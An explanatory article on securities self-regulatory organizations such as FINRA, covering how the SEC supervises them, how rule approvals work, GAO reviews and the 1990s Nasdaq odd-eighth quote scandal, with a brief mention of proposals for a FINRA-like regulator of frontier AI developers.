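# Securities self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA, and whether the model could verify compliance by frontier AI developers

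## What a securities self-regulatory organization is

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body with legal power to make and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Congress has relied on SROs to police the American securities business since the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Stock exchanges are SROs, and so is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit corporation that oversees almost all US broker-dealers that do business with the public. A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers (as a broker) or for its own account (as a dealer). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the 1934 act created, supervises both the exchanges and FINRA.

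FINRA's member firms pay most of its costs, hold seats on its board and supply some of the people who judge disciplinary cases, but FINRA can put any of them out of business. The SEC's 2004 review of the whole system, *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, treats a conflict of interest as inherent in any body that both serves its members' commercial interests and regulates them. Congress delegated regulation to such bodies despite knowing of this conflict.

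### One customer order

Suppose a customer in Ohio tells her brokerage firm to buy 100 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The firm acts as a broker, looking for a seller on her behalf. According to FINRA, the firm had to register with FINRA, the SEC, state regulators and other SROs before it could do business with the public. FINRA handles day-to-day oversight. Its staff can inspect the firm's records, and it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The SEC keeps its own power to inspect and punish the same firm. An employee who advised the customer is a registered representative, who has passed qualification exams and whom FINRA can bar from the industry.

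To find the shares, the firm can send the order to an exchange, where it can be matched with other firms' orders, or to a second broker-dealer that sells to the customer from its own inventory, away from any exchange ("over the counter"). The second firm is then acting as a dealer, and FINRA and the SEC can normally both examine and punish it, as they can the first.

An exchange is also an SRO. It writes rules for the firms that trade on it and can discipline them, so a broker-dealer that belongs to both an exchange and FINRA has two private regulators and a public one, the SEC. The exchange itself is not a FINRA member, so FINRA cannot fine it, and the SEC supervises it directly. Exchanges pay FINRA to do much of their policing. In 2025 FINRA searched trading data on behalf of 26 SROs that together operated 35 stock and options exchanges, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report*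 (2026). FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Cboe among the customers, and investigations, examinations and disciplinary work among the services. FINRA can therefore impose a penalty on an exchange's behalf. After a trade, a clearing agency, another kind of SRO overseen by the SEC, handles the transfer of shares and money.

FINRA's rules bind only member firms and the people who work for them, so it cannot fine the customer. If she bought because a relative had tipped her off about a merger, FINRA's analysts might spot the trade, and FINRA could then pass the evidence to an authority with power over her. It made 1,729 such referrals in 2025 to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement. The SEC examines FINRA's own regulatory program, budget and governance, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for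 Congress, audits how well the SEC does so.

### The four delegated functions

In rulemaking, a self-regulatory organization writes standards that bind every member. FINRA's rules, for example, require a firm's advertising to be fair, balanced and not misleading. FINRA's lawyers draft a rule and ask members, investors and others for comment. With limited exceptions, the rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it.

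An examination is an inspection of a firm's records, systems and conduct. FINRA conducts risk-based examinations based on its assessment of how risky a firm is, and "cause" examinations in response to a specific concern, such as a complaint. In 2025, FINRA counted 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and more than 6,500 cause examinations or investigations, including those still in progress at the end of the year.

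Market surveillance is the search of order and trade data for signs of manipulation or other violations. It has to cover the whole market because a manipulator may spread orders over several firms and exchanges, while an examiner sees only one firm at a time. FINRA processed 884.9 billion market events on an average day in 2025, compared with the 315.4 billion that its *Key Statistics* lists for 2020.

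In a disciplinary case, FINRA's enforcement staff bring the charges, a separate office of hearing officers adjudicates them, and the penalty may be a fine, repayment to customers, a suspension or permanent exclusion. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 individuals and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. Fines that year totaled $77.6 million, which is small compared with Wall Street's revenues. Exclusion is more severe than a fine because an expelled firm can no longer do securities business with the public, and a barred broker has to find work outside the industry.

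### Trade associations, agencies, auditors and voluntary codes

A trade association promotes its members' interests, and a firm that dislikes it can leave. FINRA lists trade associations among the outsiders it consults. Self-regulatory organizations also differ from trade associations in law, as the case of Harold Silver, a Dallas bond dealer, shows. Silver did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange, but he depended on private telephone wires to the trading desks of ten firms that did. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the wires. It gave Silver no warning, and its officials repeatedly told him that their policy was not to explain such decisions. He sued under the antitrust laws.

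In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1962), the appeals court sided with the Exchange. Judge Hays reasoned that exchanges in constant danger of antitrust liability would be reluctant to discipline anyone. The Supreme Court reversed in 1963, holding that an agreement among competitors to cut off another trader is a group boycott, which is illegal unless another statute justifies it. The Exchange Act could justify such a boycott because Congress had given exchanges the duty to police their members, but it did not justify punishing someone without notice or a hearing. An SRO may therefore take action against a firm that would be illegal for a trade association, but it must give the firm a fair procedure.

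FINRA also differs from a government agency. Its employees work for a private corporation, its board consists of industry governors and public governors (people with no material business relationship with the industry), and it is funded by fees rather than by Congress. It has authority only over its members and their staff, while the SEC can pursue anyone who breaks the securities laws. How far the Constitution allows a private body to exercise this kind of power is still disputed.

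FINRA differs from a hired auditor in that the brokerage firms it inspects do not choose it. A company selects and pays an accounting firm for an opinion on its accounts, as FINRA does for its own financial statements. A brokerage firm that dislikes its FINRA examiner cannot hire a different one, and FINRA can punish the firm. The distinction is less clear for exchanges, which pay FINRA under contract for regulatory services. FINRA expects to receive about $110 million in fees from other regulators, including exchanges, in 2026.

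The securities industry first tried a voluntary code. After the crash of 1929 had ruined their reputation, over-the-counter dealers formed a committee in 1933 to draw up good practices, and in 1936 a national organization, the Investment Bankers Conference, succeeded it. According to the SEC, only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers joined, and nothing stopped the worst firms from staying out. The SEC saw that the conference was not policing the market, but it thought regulating thousands of scattered dealers directly was impractical. Officials and leading investment bankers came to agree that an association needed legal status to do the job, and Congress provided for it in 1938. Today every broker-dealer must belong to an SRO.

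### FINRA's size

FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives for 2025. Nearly nine in ten of the firms (2,832) fall into FINRA's small-firm category. At the end of 2025, FINRA had about 3,700 employees to oversee its members, more than one for each firm. That was down from about 4,200 a year earlier because of a voluntary buyout and a reorganization.

FINRA's audited accounts show expenses of $1,715.6 million for 2025, but that includes its subsidiaries, chiefly the company that operates the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options across all markets. Without subsidiaries, FINRA's 2026 budget sets operating expenses at $1,224.1 million, about 10 percent below the 2025 budget, and allocates a further $140 million to technology and other projects. The operating budget is a better guide to the cost of supervising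 brokers, though it also covers work FINRA does for the exchanges.

### Why Congress delegated the work

Exchanges had governed themselves long before 1934, and had done it badly. The courts treated them as private clubs whose rules were a contract among the members. Before the First World War, Congress's Pujo Committee found that the New York Stock Exchange's authorities knew of manipulative trading and took no effective measures against it. By 1934, the House committee that reported the Exchange Act had concluded that "enlightened self-interest in private leadership is not sufficiently powerful" to bring about reform alone. Congress could have responded by having federal officials govern the exchanges instead. The original bill moved in that direction and would have banned several common trading practices outright.

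The leading opponent of that approach was John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce in the Roosevelt administration who had chaired its committee on exchange regulation. He argued that a government that tried to control everything directly would break down under its own weight. *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (Jennings, 1964), a law professor's history of the idea, records that Dickinson conceded some truth in the charge that self-regulation was merely a device to avoid regulation. He still thought it necessary because officials had limited time and staff. The committees behind the 1938 law made the same point about over-the-counter dealers, writing that purely governmental control would mean more branch offices, much more public money and "a minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law."

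Expertise was another reason. Trading practices were complicated, and people who worked among them could write workable rules and recognize a breach sooner than a distant official. This is a good argument, but the people who know a practice best are often those who profit from it. Jennings gives an example from the 1930s, when the SEC asked the exchanges to adopt rules on professional trading. Professional traders dominated the New York Stock Exchange's governing board, and the members were very reluctant to punish one another.

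Delegation also let the industry pay for its own regulation, and FINRA still advertises, accurately, that it works "at no cost to taxpayers." But a public agency can charge an industry too. The SEC sets a fee on securities transactions, which FINRA collects and passes to the Treasury. Sparing taxpayers is therefore a reason to make brokers pay for their regulation, but not a particular reason to have a private body carry it out. Delegation did spare Congress a much larger federal workforce.

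The argument that SROs can enforce ethical standards beyond the law is harder to answer. A statute has to define an offence with some precision, and a firm can treat customers badly without committing fraud. The 1934 Act required exchanges to have rules for disciplining conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade," a standard broad enough to cover unscrupulous conduct that legislators had not foreseen. In *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, still names the ability to enforce ethical standards as one of the two traditional advantages of an SRO, alongside its members' expertise. Cook has an interest in defending SROs, but the SEC gave the same reason in its 2004 review.

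None of these arguments explains why a private body would punish its own members when it would rather not. William O. Douglas, who became chairman of the SEC in 1937 and later sat on the Supreme Court, relied on the threat of government action. The exchanges would lead, and government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned," in the hope of never using it. He had already made such a threat in 1937, when the New York Stock Exchange refused to reform its governance and he publicly warned it to do so or face direct regulation. By May 1938 the Exchange had a salaried president from outside its membership, the beginnings of a professional staff and three governors to represent the public.

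A threat of this kind loses force if nobody believes it. Jennings, writing a quarter of a century later, called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog" that had only once used its power to alter an exchange's existing rules. Part of the problem was that suspending an entire exchange for failing to enforce its rules would have hurt investors as well as the culprits, so the SEC's power to do so was an empty threat in ordinary cases. Meanwhile, self-regulation at the American Stock Exchange had broken down completely, and investigators worked out what had happened only afterwards. The SEC's own study of the markets, finished in 1963, found that SROs tended to protect their members and that their policing weakened without vigilant supervision. On this evidence, the original case for delegation holds only where the supervising agency is willing to act and has penalties it can use.

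Dickinson's worry about the limits of government resurfaced in 2026, this time about AI. That July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. AI companies had complained of improvised federal interventions, including export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the developers' safeguards.

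## How the SEC controls the exchanges and FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC its powers over self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The SEC decides which bodies may register as SROs, approves most of their rules, reviews their penalties and can punish them for failing to enforce the law. Most of these powers took their present form in 1975. The SEC can overrule all but a few of an SRO's decisions, but it is harder to tell how vigorously it uses its powers, partly because it keeps its inspection findings about FINRA confidential.

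### Registration and compulsory membership

An exchange registers under section 6 of the act, *National securities exchanges* in the U.S. Code, by filing its rules and any other information the SEC requires. Within 90 days of publishing notice of the application, the SEC must grant it or begin proceedings that may end in a denial. The exchange must be able to comply with the act and to enforce it against its own members. An SEC staff memorandum, *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015), lists the other requirements of section 6. The exchange's rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation, and they may not discriminate unfairly or burden competition unnecessarily. Fees must be equitable. Exchanges could once choose their members, but they must now admit any broker-dealer that applies, with limited exceptions.

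A company that runs a trading venue does not have to become an SRO. Since 1998 the SEC has let "alternative trading systems," which match buyers and sellers much as exchanges do, register as broker-dealers rather than exchanges and join an SRO such as FINRA. These systems cannot exercise self-regulatory powers, and they do not have to file their rules with the SEC. In the first half of 2015, 44 of them handled 14.57 percent of share volume in exchange-listed stocks. An exchange has heavier duties but gets benefits in return, including a direct share of market data revenue and limited immunity from private lawsuits over its regulatory work.

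Dealers who trade away from exchanges come under section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added through the Maloney Act of 1938. Before the SEC can register a dealers' association under this section (*Registered securities associations* in the U.S. Code), it must determine that the association can enforce the Exchange Act and has enough members, spread widely enough, to carry out the section's purposes. FINRA, formerly the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), is the only general association registered. The National Futures Association is also registered, but only for firms dealing in futures on securities, and another agency is its main supervisor. The Exchange Act allows a rival to FINRA to apply.

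Section 15(b)(8) prohibits a registered broker-dealer from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered association, although a firm that trades only on an exchange to which it belongs is exempt. Because there is only one general association, any firm that deals with the public has to join FINRA, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) points out in *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). The worst firms stayed out of the voluntary code of the 1930s, but they can no longer stay out.

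### The duty to enforce

The remaining powers are in section 19. Under section 19(g), an SRO must obey the act and its own rules, and must enforce both against its members unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse." FINRA therefore enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules.

Section 19(d) requires an SRO to notify the SEC promptly when it imposes a final penalty or rejects an applicant for membership. The person affected normally has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. (A different federal agency handles reviews for some banks and clearing agencies.) The penalty stays in force in the meantime unless the SEC suspends it. Under section 19(e), the SEC must set the penalty aside unless it finds for itself that the person did what the SRO alleged and that this broke a valid rule. It can also cancel or reduce a penalty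 that is "excessive or oppressive" or that needlessly burdens competition.

Section 19(e) does not let the SEC increase a penalty. An appeal can protect a broker from an SRO that is too harsh, but it does not help a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient or who never saw it bring a case. To deal with leniency, the SEC can bring its own case against the broker, and under section 19(h) it can suspend a firm from its SRO for up to twelve months or expel it.

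Section 19(h) also lets the SEC act against an SRO that has broken the rules or failed without good reason to enforce them. After a hearing, the SEC can censure the SRO, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. It can also remove or censure an officer or director who willfully broke the law, abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce compliance. A 2010 amendment extended this power to former officers and directors.

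The SEC is very unlikely to revoke FINRA's registration, because more than 3,000 firms would lose the membership they need to deal with the public and would have no other association to join. In the 1960s Jennings made a similar objection to suspending an exchange, but customers of a suspended exchange might have been able to trade elsewhere. Censure, restrictions and the removal of executives are more believable threats because the SEC can use them without shutting down the brokerage business.

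Section 19(c) lets the SEC rewrite the rules of any SRO except a clearing agency, without the SRO's consent. The SEC must publish the new text with its reasons and let interested people argue against it in person as well as in writing. A rule changed this way legally counts as the SRO's and not the SEC's, so FINRA would have to enforce the rule against its members even if it had opposed the change.

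### What Congress changed in 1975

The original 1934 act gave exchanges much more freedom. An exchange could adopt any rule that did not conflict with the act or the SEC's regulations, generally without prior approval. The SEC could order changes to some rules, but it hardly ever did.

The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975* gave the SEC the same powers over exchanges, dealer associations and clearing agencies, as one declared aim was "to make uniform" its authority over SROs. Congress also set more detailed standards for exchange rules in section 6 and required SROs to file their rule changes with the SEC. Many of these changes could not take effect without the SEC's approval. Congress kept the SROs in place even though, as the SEC recalled in its 2004 review, Congress accepted that they had not always performed as hoped.

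An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result the "federalization" of self-regulation. Douglas had wanted the government to keep a shotgun behind the door, but the essay describes the SEC after 1975 as "standing in the room." That description fits rulemaking, where the SEC now sees every rule change. It fits day-to-day inspection less well, since FINRA's staff still do most of that work and the SEC checks a sample of it.

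### A rule change on day trading

A recent FINRA proposal shows how the approval process works. FINRA had long required "pattern day traders," customers who buy and sell the same security within a day at least four times in five business days, to keep at least $25,000 in their margin accounts. These accounts let customers trade partly with money borrowed from the broker. FINRA wanted to abolish both the category and the $25,000 minimum. Brokers would instead check whether any margin customer's holdings had fallen short of the required cushion during the day, either by blocking risky trades in real time or by calculating the shortfall after the close.

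FINRA argued that the old rule had lost one of its main justifications. Regulators had worried that commissions would eat up the returns of people who traded too often, but many customers now pay no commission. FINRA also expected the change to cut brokers' costs and bring more retail investors into the market. Investor advocates might reasonably see that last effect less favorably than brokers would.

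FINRA filed the proposal on December 29, 2025, and the SEC published it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, on January 14, 2026. The statutory periods start on the publication date. The table shows how they apply to this filing.

| Days after publication | What the SEC must do | Date for this filing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Approve, disapprove or begin formal proceedings | February 28, 2026 |
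| 90 | Do the same, if it has extended the first deadline | April 14, 2026 |
| 180 | Approve or disapprove, if it has begun proceedings | July 13, 2026 |
| 240 | Do the same, if it has extended the third deadline | September 11, 2026 |

The public had until February 4 to comment. On January 28, the SEC extended its first deadline to the full 90 days. FINRA answered the comment letters on March 18, and on April 2 it amended the proposal, changing only the language on when the rule would be implemented. The SEC approved the rule on April 14, the last day of the extended deadline, according to its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). The approval was "accelerated" in that the SEC did not wait for comments on the amendment. Because the SEC decided by day 90, the two later deadlines never applied.

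If the SEC had missed the April deadline without beginning proceedings, the law would have treated the rule as approved. The same happens if the SEC begins proceedings and then fails to decide in time. Congress set this timetable in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. The default favors the SRO, because a slow or understaffed SEC cannot stop a rule by doing nothing.

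The SEC must approve a rule that it finds consistent with the Exchange Act, even if it would have written a different one, and it must disapprove a rule if it cannot make that finding. The five commissioners do not have to vote each time, because they have delegated authority to approve or disapprove FINRA rules to the staff of the Division of Trading and Markets.

Some rule changes skip this process and take effect as soon as the SRO files them. These include fees, purely administrative changes, interpretations of existing rules, and other types that the SEC has specified by regulation. FINRA used the last category for a filing on the waiting periods for people who fail a qualification exam, which appeared in the Federal Register in July 2026. The SEC can suspend a change within 60 days of its filing, and must then begin proceedings to decide whether to approve it. FINRA can enforce the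 change until the SEC suspends it, so it can start charging a new fee, even to non-members, before the SEC has decided whether the fee is lawful.

### Firms that belong to several SROs

A broker-dealer that belongs to FINRA and five exchanges has six private regulators, and section 19(g) requires each of them to enforce the same federal laws against it. Unless they divide the work, six sets of examiners could ask for the same records. Section 17(d) of the act lets the SEC relieve an SRO of part of this duty when another SRO will carry it out.

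The SEC has adopted two rules to reduce duplicate oversight of firms that belong to more than one SRO. Under Rule 17d-1, which dates from 1976, the SEC names one SRO to check a shared member's financial condition, including whether it has enough capital. The other SROs were still responsible for examining the firm's sales practices and trading. Rule 17d-2 addresses this remaining duplication by letting SROs propose a joint plan to divide the work. After public notice and comment, the SEC can declare a plan effective if it finds the plan is in the public interest.

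Some plans cover two SROs. In April 2026 the SEC approved an amended *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2026) between FINRA and Investors Exchange, a stock exchange, less than two weeks after they filed it. Other plans cover most of the industry. One, on how firms sell options, includes FINRA and exchanges run by Cboe, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, and the SEC approved an amended version in August 2026. A third plan, from May 2026, concerns certain trading rules for exchange-listed stocks. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Rope 40 Exchanges Into One Giant Oversight Tangle*, a summary of the SEC's order, FINRA examines the shared firms that are its members, and one designated exchange examines each of the others.

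An exchange that pays FINRA under a contract to police its market keeps the legal duty to enforce, while a plan under Rule 17d-2 transfers that duty for the firms and rules it covers. The transfer saves brokers from repeated inspections, but if FINRA misses a violation at one of those firms, no other SRO has to find it, and the SEC's own examiners become the main check.

### How the SEC inspects FINRA

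The SEC's office of FINRA and Securities Industry Oversight inspects FINRA and the body that writes rules for the municipal bond market. GAO describes several kinds of review. In a program inspection, the office examines one of FINRA's own operations, such as how it manages conflicts of interest. In an oversight examination, it reviews FINRA's examination of a particular brokerage firm, typically after other SEC examiners have found problems at the firm that FINRA might have missed. It can also compare FINRA's work on one subject across many firms. Since fiscal year 2021, it has followed up to check whether FINRA fixed significant deficiencies. Between inspections, it meets regularly with FINRA's departments and reviews tips and complaints about FINRA.

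The oversight examinations are probably the best test of whether FINRA does its job, because the SEC's examiners can compare FINRA's conclusions about a firm with their own findings there. But the office usually begins an examination after a referral, so the firms examined are not a random sample, and even a full list of the results would not show how often FINRA misses something.

Section 964 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires GAO to review this oversight every three years and lists ten subjects, including FINRA's governance, executive pay, examinations, funding, arbitration service and the effectiveness of its rules. The first review, in 2012, was the most critical. As InvestmentNews reported in *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*, GAO found that the SEC had carried out "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive compensation. GAO also said FINRA should review its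 existing rules to see whether they worked, which it was not doing systematically.

Later reviews recorded improvements. *SEC Can Further Enhance Its Oversight Program of FINRA* (2015) found that the SEC had generally followed government auditing standards in a selection of inspections, though GAO did not check whether the inspectors' findings were correct. By 2018 the SEC had covered all ten subjects, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA*. *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021) examined 69 SEC reviews from fiscal years 2018 to 2020, which typically focused on FINRA's policies and procedures and how it carried them out. GAO recommended that the SEC set measurable goals for its oversight and track how serious its findings were.

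The SEC did so in 2022. GAO's 2024 review covered the 21 program inspections that the SEC began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, an average of seven a year. The inspections covered eight of the ten subjects, and the SEC covered the other two in separate work. Nine of the 21 inspections covered FINRA's transparency, more than any other subject.

The SEC had also measured itself against its new goals, using 19 inspections and examinations completed in fiscal year 2023. FINRA had agreed to correct more than the target share of findings above a certain level of seriousness. The SEC could not assess another goal, on how quickly FINRA corrected findings, because it had made no findings serious enough to count. Officials told GAO that they expected such findings to be rare. The public cannot tell whether FINRA had no grave weaknesses that year or the SEC set the threshold very high, because the SEC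 withheld the findings, the targets and the definitions of the levels.

GAO had delivered a fuller version of the report in July 2024. The public version, released that November, leaves out whatever the SEC considered sensitive, and the SEC had more sentences removed when it read the draft. In *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again*, the trade publication Financial Planning objected that GAO's reviews may be the only regular, independent look at this part of Wall Street regulation. There is a case for some secrecy, because a dishonest broker could exploit a list of current gaps in FINRA's inspections. It is harder to see why the SEC could not publish old findings once FINRA had corrected them, or at least say how many there were. The GAO reviews are good evidence that the SEC inspects FINRA regularly and on a wide range of subjects, but weak evidence of how well FINRA performs.

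### How often the SEC says no

The SEC's public list of FINRA filings, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, gives each release's date and file number, but neither it nor GAO's 2024 review counts approvals and disapprovals. A low disapproval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because it might mean that the SEC approves rules with little scrutiny or that FINRA drops or amends the ones SEC staff dislike. According to the Cato essay, the SEC has also pressured SROs informally, and a list of formal decisions would show little of that pressure.

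The SEC does not approve all of FINRA's proposals at the first stage. In January 2026 FINRA proposed a new Rule 3290 on the outside activities of people who work for brokers. On May 1 the SEC began formal proceedings on whether to approve or disapprove it, even though FINRA had already amended the text. The SEC also began proceedings on a change to FINRA's rule on communications with the public, in an *Order Instituting Proceedings to Determine Whether to Approve or Disapprove*. Such an order gives opponents another chance to argue and the SEC several more months to decide, but it is not a rejection.

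Formal action against an SRO is a more drastic step, and the SEC publishes no convenient total of these actions either. It has penalized several exchanges for lax policing. Its best-known case against a dealers' association came in 1996, when it brought proceedings against NASD over price collusion among dealers in the Nasdaq market, which NASD then owned. The SEC was particularly troubled that NASD's regulatory staff were not independent enough of the people running that market.

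## How NASD became FINRA

At the time of the SEC's 1996 case, NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. After a scandal over prices, NASD moved Nasdaq and its own regulatory staff into separate subsidiaries. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange then became companies owned by outside shareholders. In 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokerage firms and renamed itself FINRA, which polices stock markets but does not own one.

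### Odd-eighth quotes

Nasdaq opened in 1971 and was the second-largest US stock market by 1996. It depended on competing dealers, called market makers, who each posted a "bid" price at which they would buy a stock and a higher "ask" price at which they would sell it. The highest bid and the lowest ask were the "inside quotes," and small customers usually had to trade at those prices. The gap between them, the inside spread, was what a customer would lose per share by buying and immediately selling, before commission.

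Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. An odd-eighth quote ends in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. A quote of $20 3/4 is even-eighth, because 3/4 equals 6/8. In an example from the SEC's 1996 report on NASD, dealer A bids $20 and asks $20 3/4, dealer B bids $20 1/4 and asks $21, and dealer C bids $20 1/2 and asks $21 1/4. The inside quotes are C's bid and A's ask, so the inside spread is a quarter of a dollar.

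Suppose A wants to attract more buyers and would accept $20 5/8. If A posts that price, the inside spread falls to an eighth, and a customer who buys 1,000 shares pays $20,625 instead of $20,750. But if A avoids odd eighths, the next price down is $20 1/2, which C is already bidding. A would have to give up the whole spread to offer a better price, so the ask stays at $20 3/4 and the customer pays $125 more.

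*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths in 70 of them, including Apple. This implied an inside spread of at least 25 cents. The paper tested innocent explanations, such as differences in how heavily the stocks traded, or a theory that traders use fewer price steps to make bargaining quicker. None of them accounted for the pattern, which raised the question of whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

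Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. The dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, so the old spreads were probably wider than real competition would have allowed. Publicity may not have been the only cause. At a May 24 meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns, a senior NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads.

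Some economists rejected the charge of collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, blamed "preference trading," in which a broker sends its orders to a favored dealer who promises to match the inside quotes. A dealer who posts a better price then wins little extra business, so dealers have little reason to post one. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchanges. Spreads fell sharply and immediately in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. Barclay consulted for investors who were suing the market makers. His result makes it unlikely that these stocks were simply expensive to trade, but it does not rule out preference trading, because that was a feature of Nasdaq, which the stocks had left.

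### What NASD knew

Stronger evidence came from recordings of the dealers' phone calls. The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the fall of 1994, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of these tapes, took testimony and analyzed more than a year of market data. The SEC published the results in August 1996 under section 21(a) of the Exchange Act, which lets it report on an investigation.

The SEC found that dealers followed a convention of quoting a stock only in even eighths when their own bid and ask were at least 3/4 of a dollar apart. Before May 1994, dealers observed the convention in more than 80 percent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier, or over 3,200 stocks. Traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them in it, and some called it an "ethic" or a "tradition." Dealers who broke it got harassing phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

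Preference trading helps explain why dealers cared so much about one another's quotes. Each filled its own customers' orders at the inside price, so one dealer's better quote cut everyone's profit. But dealers acting independently would not have needed to harass each other. They also quoted differently on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the general public could not see. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than Nasdaq's inside quotes. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers found an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC believed the convention harmed investors with or without one.

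NASD had known about this for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention and the phone calls that enforced it, with NASD's lawyers and surveillance staff in the room. The committee decided that a traders' association should handle the matter. In June 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo to NASD's management that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, NASD publicly denied its findings and paid for research to discredit them.

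NASD also enforced its rules unevenly. Market makers hated how heavily some small firms used a system that automatically filled small orders at the market makers' posted prices. NASD listed a telephone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and ran special examinations of these firms. It was much gentler with market makers who broke the "firm quote" rule by refusing to trade at their own posted prices. It pursued those cases only if the victim complained in writing, and a complainant who won still did not get the trade. Firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, including the industry's largest, faced two formal cases of this kind in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993, two in 1994, and 13 in 1995, when the SEC was investigating.

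The SEC traced these failures to members' control of NASD and to NASD's ownership of Nasdaq. Committees of members, many of them market makers, proposed trading rules, decided whether the staff could bring charges, and judged the cases. A review that NASD commissioned in 1994, led by former senator Warren Rudman, described the Trading Committee as "quite literally, a traders' committee." Nasdaq was also competing with the New York Stock Exchange for company listings. NASD worried that wide spreads would drive companies away, and it treated the spreads as a commercial problem even though they were also a sign that its members might be breaking the law. The SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

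### The 1996 settlement

NASD settled without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC censured it and ordered it to carry out undertakings. NASD's boards had authorized $25 million and committed another $75 million over five years for better surveillance systems and more staff. NASD was to spend this money on its own regulatory work, so it was not a fine.

Several of the undertakings reduced the dealers' control. The district committees lost their power to veto charges, and professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings, although industry members would still hold a majority on each panel. NASD promised to protect its staff from members' commercial interests and to maintain an internal audit office that reported directly to the board. It also agreed to build an audit trail that followed each order from receipt to execution.

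NASD also had to repeal or rewrite its "excess spread" rule, which limited each dealer's spread to 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. NASD had adopted the rule partly to narrow spreads, but a dealer who quoted a narrower spread could force rivals to narrow theirs, which gave those rivals another reason to pressure that dealer.

By the time of the settlement, NASD had adopted most of the Rudman committee's plan. One new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, handled regulation, and another, The Nasdaq Stock Market, ran the market. Half the directors of each came from outside the industry, as did a majority of the parent's board. This gave the regulators their own management, but NASD still owned the market they policed.

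The SEC also changed the market's rules. Starting on January 20, 1997, it phased in requirements that brought market makers' orders on systems such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Dealers could no longer offer better prices on those systems while keeping their public quotes wide. The new rules could benefit customers even if NASD's policing failed again.

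### Exchanges become shareholder-owned companies

Nasdaq demutualized, meaning that it changed from an exchange owned by members into a company owned by shareholders. NASD, the membership association that had owned it, sold its stake in stages but kept a preferred share that gave it voting control until Nasdaq could operate as an exchange in its own right. On June 30, 2006, the SEC approved the changes to NASD's rules that the separation required (SEC, 2006). As a registered exchange, Nasdaq became an SRO itself.

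The New York Stock Exchange gave up member ownership the same year, when it combined with Archipelago Holdings, the owner of an electronic exchange, to form NYSE Group. The new company put its regulatory staff in a subsidiary, NYSE Regulation, with a wholly independent board.

A member-owned exchange may be lenient because the people it would have to punish also run it. Shareholder ownership weakens that motive but adds commercial ones. Broker-dealers are an exchange's customers, and they can send their orders to a rival if they find its inspectors too strict. Inspectors also cost money that could otherwise go to shareholders. An exchange may also be tempted to treat the broker-dealers that run competing trading systems too harshly.

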